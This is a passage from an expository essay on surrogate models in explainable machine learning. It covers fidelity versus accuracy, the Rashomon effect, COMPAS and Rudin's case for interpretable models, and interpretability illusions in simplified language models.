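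If readers mainly care about decisions, the three-leaf tree is the better choice. The analyst would report that it reproduces all the lender's decisions, but that its score is typically off by 0.26 and at most by 1. The errors are largest for applicants with the highest or lowest incomes whose credit history is either average or the longest possible.

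## What high fidelity does not show

The hand-drawn four-leaf tree reproduces every decision the lender makes. That fidelity doesn't establish that the tree has captured something true about borrowers, that the lender's model relies on the same features, that the match will hold for new kinds of applicant, or that people who see the tree will be better at judging the model.

### What the model learned about the world

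Eshbaugh compared three models of medical insurance costs: a neural network, a linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs, and a linear model fitted directly to the costs. The surrogate matched the network's outputs closely, with an R-squared of 0.92. The table shows how well each model predicted the actual costs.

| Model | R-squared against actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
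| Linear model fitted to the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate of the network | 0.67 |

Eshbaugh attributes the network's advantage to parts of its function that the surrogate doesn't capture. This can explain why the network beats both linear models, but not why the linear model fitted directly to the costs beats the surrogate, since that model misses those parts too.

Suppose the network gave the true average cost for every kind of customer. Actual costs would then differ from its outputs only by noise unrelated to the features, and with enough data such noise doesn't move a least-squares fit. The surrogate and the direct fit would coincide. More generally, write $y$ for the actual cost and $b$ for the direct fit. If both linear models are least-squares fits to the same cases, then

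$$E[(y-g)^2]=E[(y-b)^2]+E[(b-g)^2],$$

and $b-g$ is the best linear fit to the network's error, $y-f$. The surrogate therefore does worse than the direct fit only to the extent that the network's errors follow a linear trend, for example if it increasingly underestimates costs as customers get older.

Here the gap is 0.78 − 0.67 = 0.11 of the variance in costs, while the network's total error is 0.13. Taken literally, these figures imply that a linear correction would raise the network's R-squared from 0.87 to 0.98. Training usually removes such simple errors, so some of the gap probably has another source, such as fitting the models to one set of cases and scoring them on another. The experiment shows that a close copy can be a poor predictor, but the size of the loss in accuracy is doubtful.

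Even an exact copy of the lender's formula can mislead readers about borrowers. If repayment depended on income alone, the copy would still contain the formula's interaction between income and credit history, and a reader could easily mistake this for a real pattern in repayment.

Eshbaugh's housing experiment shows that fidelity and accuracy can change separately. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house values using the middle 80% of the income distribution, then tested it on that range and on the lowest and highest tenths. The errors below are root mean squared errors against actual house values, so lower is better.

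| Incomes | Fidelity (R-squared) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

At the highest incomes, the network's error was nearly 80% larger than in the middle range, but fidelity was about the same. Anyone who used fidelity to judge the network's accuracy there would have missed the problem. At the lowest incomes, fidelity was much lower, although the network was almost as accurate as in the middle range.

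The surrogate was also more accurate than the network at the highest incomes, which is useful for predicting house values but a problem for understanding the network. In *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, Bewley takes up a 2004 argument by Zhou. When a black box misclassifies a case, a surrogate can match the black box's output or the true label, but not both. A surrogate that corrects the black box's mistakes also hides them. Bewley and Zhou therefore argue that an analyst should choose one aim. Accuracy is irrelevant if the surrogate is meant to explain the black box. If it is meant to replace the black box, only accuracy matters, and it counts in favour of TREPAN's trees that they were more accurate than trees grown on the true labels.

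Explanations can still help people learn about the world by suggesting what to test. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) separates understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon it predicts, and gives an example from research on type 2 diabetes. Klein and colleagues applied explanation methods to networks that analysed images of pancreas tissue. The explanations drew attention to fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin. The researchers then measured the distances between islets and fat cells and found that they were significantly shorter in people with diabetes, after controlling for age, sex and body mass index. The evidence about diabetes came from these measurements, because the explanations alone showed only what the networks responded to.

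### Which features the model uses

Suppose that income and credit history always rise and fall together, so that $x_2=x_1$ for every real applicant. The lender's score for these people is $x_1+2x_1^2$. Now take any surrogate of the form

$$g(x)=\tfrac23+a\,x_1+(1-a)\,x_2.$$

Since the two features are equal, $a$ cancels out and all of these surrogates make the same prediction for any given applicant. They all have an R-squared of 0.48, but a reader would interpret them very differently.

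| $a$ | Coefficient on income | Coefficient on history | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Only income matters |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Both matter equally |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Only history matters |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | Income counts against the applicant |

Neither data from more real applicants nor held-out tests would settle how to divide the weight between the two features. The software still has to return one division, which depends on its penalty. Ridge regression splits the weight equally, while the Lasso penalty is the same for all values of $a$ from 0 to 1. The division it returns is not evidence about the lender in either case.

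Fidelity becomes more informative as the features differ more. If income and history only have to stay within 0.5 of each other, the best surrogate using income alone has an R-squared of 0.54, and the best using history alone has 0.40. Most real data lies between these cases, and the closer two features are, the weaker a small difference in fidelity is as evidence of which one $f$ uses.

The direct test is to change one feature and query $f$ again. An applicant at (0.5, 0.5) has a score of 1. Lowering history by 0.1 reduces the score to 0.9, and lowering income by 0.1 reduces it to 0.8. The lender's formula therefore uses both features, and at this point income affects the score twice as much as history does. A drawback of this test is that it queries $f$ about applicants who don't exist.

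*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses models that predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Most of them use age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the available data, but not race itself. A surrogate could therefore match such a model fairly well with a rule based on race. Rudin thinks this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. The linear model depended on race after allowing for age and criminal history, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS appears to be nonlinear in age and criminal history, so race may have compensated for nonlinear effects that the linear model couldn't represent.

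This criticism doesn't show that COMPAS treats racial groups alike. Scores can be higher on average for one group even if the model doesn't use race as an input, and a simple comparison of the groups would reveal the difference. The surrogate can't establish the reason for it. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, which would at least discourage readers from taking the coefficients as a list of what the black box uses.

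Trees and rule lists have the same problem. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, quotes Letham and colleagues' warning that interpretable models generally aren't unique. Most problems have many equally good ones, and nobody knows in advance which one the algorithm will return. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For example, trees fitted repeatedly to one diabetes forest differed in a third of their nodes even at the largest sample size.

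Páez seems to go too far in attributing the effect to the lack of a ground truth for surrogates, since a surrogate can be checked against $f$. Querying $f$ would rule out the surrogate with $a=-1$ as an account of how income affects the output at (0.5, 0.5). But queries can't settle which simplification to prefer, since no linear formula reproduces $x_1+2x_1x_2$ everywhere.

Methods with better theoretical foundations have the same problem. Oh cites a 2024 proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that common ways of scoring features, including SHAP, can be no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves. Methods designed to answer a specific question about the model were more reliable. One of the simplest is to change one feature and run $f$ again.

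### Whether the match holds on new inputs

Suppose the lender now enters a market where customers with higher incomes have shorter histories, so that $x_2=-x_1$. Of the two surrogates that tied at 0.48, the one that uses only income now has an R-squared of −2.1, and the one that uses only history has −4.0. Both are much worse than predicting the average score for everyone, and no test on the original applicants could have shown which would do worse.

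Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models on strings of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. Each closing bracket had to match the most recent unclosed opening one. The models learned to predict closing brackets far from their opening ones perfectly on familiar arrangements and almost perfectly on new ones. On strings with deeper nesting than in training, they were right about 75% of the time.

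Friedman and colleagues then simplified the model's second attention layer, which finds the bracket that needs closing. They kept only the few directions along which its internal representations varied most across 1,000 training strings. Researchers use this kind of simplified model as they would a surrogate, to draw conclusions about the original, although it isn't fitted to the original's outputs. With four directions kept, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. A researcher who studied only the simplified model would have wrongly concluded that the original couldn't handle new arrangements.

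A different simplification erred in the other direction and would have made the network look more capable than it was. Attention normally spreads its weight over several positions, and Friedman and colleagues forced it to put all the weight on the highest-scoring one. The simplified model was faithful to the original on familiar and new arrangements, including long strings. But it was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper nesting, so fidelity on one kind of unfamiliar input did not guarantee fidelity on another.

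A similar pattern appeared in larger models trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. Their simplified versions matched them more closely on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go, and the gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on such words to 75% for Java and to as little as 61% for the other languages. But the match was not clearly worse on Java functions nested more deeply than those in training, perhaps because other clues in real code make the right bracket easy to guess.

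Part of the explanation may be that a network represents some features much more strongly than others, regardless of how much its output depends on them. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows this in a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. The network could identify the easy feature perfectly from just the two strongest components of its representations, but it needed at least four to identify the hard one better than chance. If familiar inputs mostly require the easy feature, a simplified model can match the original on them while lacking the components needed for other inputs. All these networks were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time, so the size of the gap in a large language model is an open question.

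High fidelity on test cases also doesn't show that a surrogate will perform as well as the original when it controls something, because its own actions determine which inputs it sees next. Bewley describes an earlier experiment in which decision trees copied models that drive a car. The largest trees matched the original on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. A tree that steers slightly differently from the original soon reaches positions on the road that the original never visited, which the fidelity score doesn't cover.

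Analysts can check for a loss of fidelity before the true outcomes are known, because the check requires only inputs from the new population and access to $f$. In Eshbaugh's housing experiment, analysts could have detected the drop in fidelity from 0.65 to 0.29 at the lowest incomes without any house prices. They would have needed prices to detect the network's own failure at the highest incomes.

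### Whether people judge the model better

A faithful surrogate helps only if people can use it to reach better conclusions about $f$. Many studies measure something easier, such as whether people can read the surrogate. When Bastani and colleagues gave students a tree extracted from a diabetes model, the tree itself supplied the right answers. Suppose a loan officer can predict a surrogate's decision 90% of the time, and the surrogate matches the lender 80% of the time. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the officer predicts the lender's decision only

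$$0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=74\%$$

of the time. A study that tested the officer on the surrogate alone would report 90%.

Studies that test people on the model or the task have had mixed results. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) reviews several from both sides of the debate. In the most encouraging one, by Senoner and colleagues (2024), radiologists used an AI system to identify lung lesions. Their accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher when they also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the system, and they were more likely to follow its correct predictions and overrule its wrong ones. In another study, by Wang and Yin (2021), explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its input changed.

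Other studies in the review suggest the opposite. Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that explanations containing no information could produce about as much reported trust as real ones. Vered and colleagues (2023) found that explanations sometimes made people rely on automation more uncritically. Jesus and colleagues (2021) reported cases in which people and an AI system performed worse as a team with explanations than without them. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) found that some methods produced reassuring explanations for untrained networks.

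These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. An explanation can raise trust without making that trust better founded. The study of radiologists is the most relevant to a decision about deployment because it measured correct diagnoses, but it tested highlighted regions of an image rather than a fitted surrogate. The best evidence for surrogates is still the experiment in which most people chose the better of two newsgroup classifiers after seeing LIME's explanations. The misleading words in that experiment were easy to spot, but it would be harder to notice that a lender's model gives slightly too much weight to credit history.

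Researchers often don't test explanations with users. According to a survey that Páez cites, only 36 of 117 papers that evaluated explanations of what would have changed the result included a user study. People can also deliberately build a model so that its surrogate explanations hide its bias, and Páez notes that both LIME and SHAP are vulnerable to this.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

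If surrogates can mislead in these ways, an organisation might do better to use a model that needs no explanation. Rudin published the best-known version of this argument, which concerns high-stakes decisions such as bail and medical treatment, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. The argument rests on several separate claims.

Rudin's most important claim is that black boxes are often no more accurate than interpretable models, mainly on structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of previous arrests. On a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team more, because they could find errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. In a 2018 competition to explain a black box for FICO credit data, interpretable models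 performed as well as black boxes, and an additive model that needed no separate explanation won one of the prizes.

Rudin also compares COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information, with three rules produced by an algorithm called CORELS. The rules predict an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences,
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

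The two had similar error rates on data from Broward County in Florida. This is weaker evidence about machine learning than it appears, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, as Rudin points out, and it would probably be readable if its owner published it. Páez describes a fairer comparison by Jung and colleagues, in which a checklist with two features did about as well as random forests with 64 for decisions about releasing defendants before trial.

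Rudin next argues that explanations must be wrong, because nobody would need the black box if a surrogate matched it perfectly. If the surrogate matches 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is incorrect, and the user can't trust any of them without knowing which are wrong. The exact trees that Vidal and colleagues extracted from random forests fit the first half of this argument well. If such a tree is small enough to read, the organisation might as well use it instead of the forest.

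But a surrogate can match one of a model's outputs exactly and not another. The hand-drawn tree copies the lender's decisions but not its scores. A lender that also uses the score to set interest rates would still need $f$, even though the tree correctly describes who gets a loan. The second half of the argument depends on users being unable to tell which explanations are wrong. Johansson and colleagues estimate fidelity separately for each leaf, which lets users set aside the least reliable explanations but doesn't guarantee that any single one is correct.

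Rudin adds practical objections that apply even to faithful explanations. A judge may know something that COMPAS doesn't use, such as the seriousness of the current crime, and has no principled way to combine it with a score from a black box. Long questionnaires also lead to mistakes. If staff enter each of 130 answers wrongly 1% of the time, independently, then 73% of forms contain at least one error ($1-0.99^{130}$). A surrogate doesn't correct these errors, and it gives the organisation a second model to check.

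Rudin uses the Rashomon effect to argue that good interpretable models are likely to exist even for problems that nobody has tried yet. Finite data usually can't single out one best model, so many different models are about equally accurate. The larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. The variety that makes a surrogate's features hard to interpret therefore also makes a readable replacement more likely to exist. Rudin presents this as a reason to expect such models, not a guarantee, and finding one can be computationally hard.

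Rudin proposes two rules for governments. The stricter one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### When accuracy or control is missing

Complex models are sometimes more accurate than simple ones. Eshbaugh's network predicted insurance costs better than a linear model did, and Craven chose his tasks because networks beat decision trees on them. Neither case refutes Rudin, since an additive model with a few interactions might match the network's accuracy and still be readable. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* lists such models among those that appear to avoid the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in credit lending.

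The claim is less certain for data other than tables of meaningful features. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* agrees with Rudin but acknowledges that black boxes can express more than traditional linear models when training data is plentiful. For images, Rudin points to networks that classify a bird by comparing its head or feathers with examples from the training data. These were about as accurate as the original networks, but they were built from them. Language models are harder still because their inputs aren't a short list of features that a rule could use.

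*A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) gives the usual reason for keeping a black box in such cases. The black box still makes the predictions, so its accuracy is preserved, and the surrogate provides the interpretation. This is true, but the people affected still receive decisions from a model that nobody can understand. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much accuracy the organisation would lose by giving up the black box, which Rudin's weaker rule would require it to find out.

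Many people who need explanations, such as refused customers, journalists and outside auditors, can't replace the model a company uses. ProPublica could have built a transparent alternative to COMPAS, but that wouldn't have revealed how COMPAS scored anyone. Rudin proposes changing the law so that fewer opaque models are used. Until that happens, only the company can follow the advice to use an interpretable model, and outsiders can only query the existing one.

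Even Rudin accepts that explanations can expose faults. One network trained on hospital X-rays had learned to use the word "portable" printed on the images, which described the equipment rather than the patient's lungs. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed this. An explanation can help find faults without being right every time, because the analyst can check each suspicion against the black box.

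### Surrogates as idealised models

Some philosophers reject the demand for perfect fidelity. Physicists learn from the ideal gas law even though no real gas consists of particles without volume. Oh argues that surrogates can give understanding in the same way if their users know where the simplification departs from the truth, a condition Oh calls "bounded factivity". Interpretable models of the world are also simplifications, so Oh sees no reason to accept them and reject surrogates.

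An interpretable model can be wrong about the world, but a surrogate can also be wrong about the decision it is meant to explain. If the lender used the four-leaf tree to make its decisions, "your credit history is −0.5 or below" would be the actual reason for refusing the applicant at (0.5, −0.8), however badly the tree predicted repayment. If the lender uses $f$, the same sentence explains the refusal only as well as the tree matches $f$. Oh also acknowledges that bounded factivity has no measurable criteria yet, so it doesn't specify how large a departure is too large.

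Páez agrees that simple surrogates can give understanding, but doubts that they are idealisations in either of the usual senses. Scientists make some idealisations because the full calculation is too difficult, and expect to put the missing detail back later. Putting all the detail back into a surrogate would only recreate the black box. Other idealisations keep the true causes of a phenomenon and leave out everything that makes no difference. We can't claim that a surrogate does this when many equally accurate ones use different features.

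Páez concludes that surrogate models are valuable for what they enable people to do. On this view, someone understands a model if they can use it successfully and say how its output would change under different conditions. A surrogate counts as an aid to understanding only if it approximates the model reasonably well and tests with its intended users show that they can interpret it. Hatherley and colleagues defend the use of such explanations in medicine on similar grounds. Doctors' own explanations often don't describe how they reached a judgement, but colleagues and patients rely on them anyway.

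This defence requires a demanding test, because a surrogate that helps with one question can fail at another. The global surrogate $g=x_1$ helps a manager who wants to know which applicants tend to score well, but it misleads the refused applicant. The local surrogate helps that applicant but not the manager.

Páez's example shows how easily a what-if question about a model turns into one about the world. He thinks that patients would benefit most from the tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from their diabetes model, because it shows that lower cholesterol and less smoking go with a lower predicted risk. But the same tree also gives a lower risk to certain patients with a fungal nail infection. That may be accurate about the model, but it doesn't mean that catching the infection would help prevent diabetes. Páez accepts that surrogates don't identify causes, and treats the correlations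 they show as a starting point for investigating causes.
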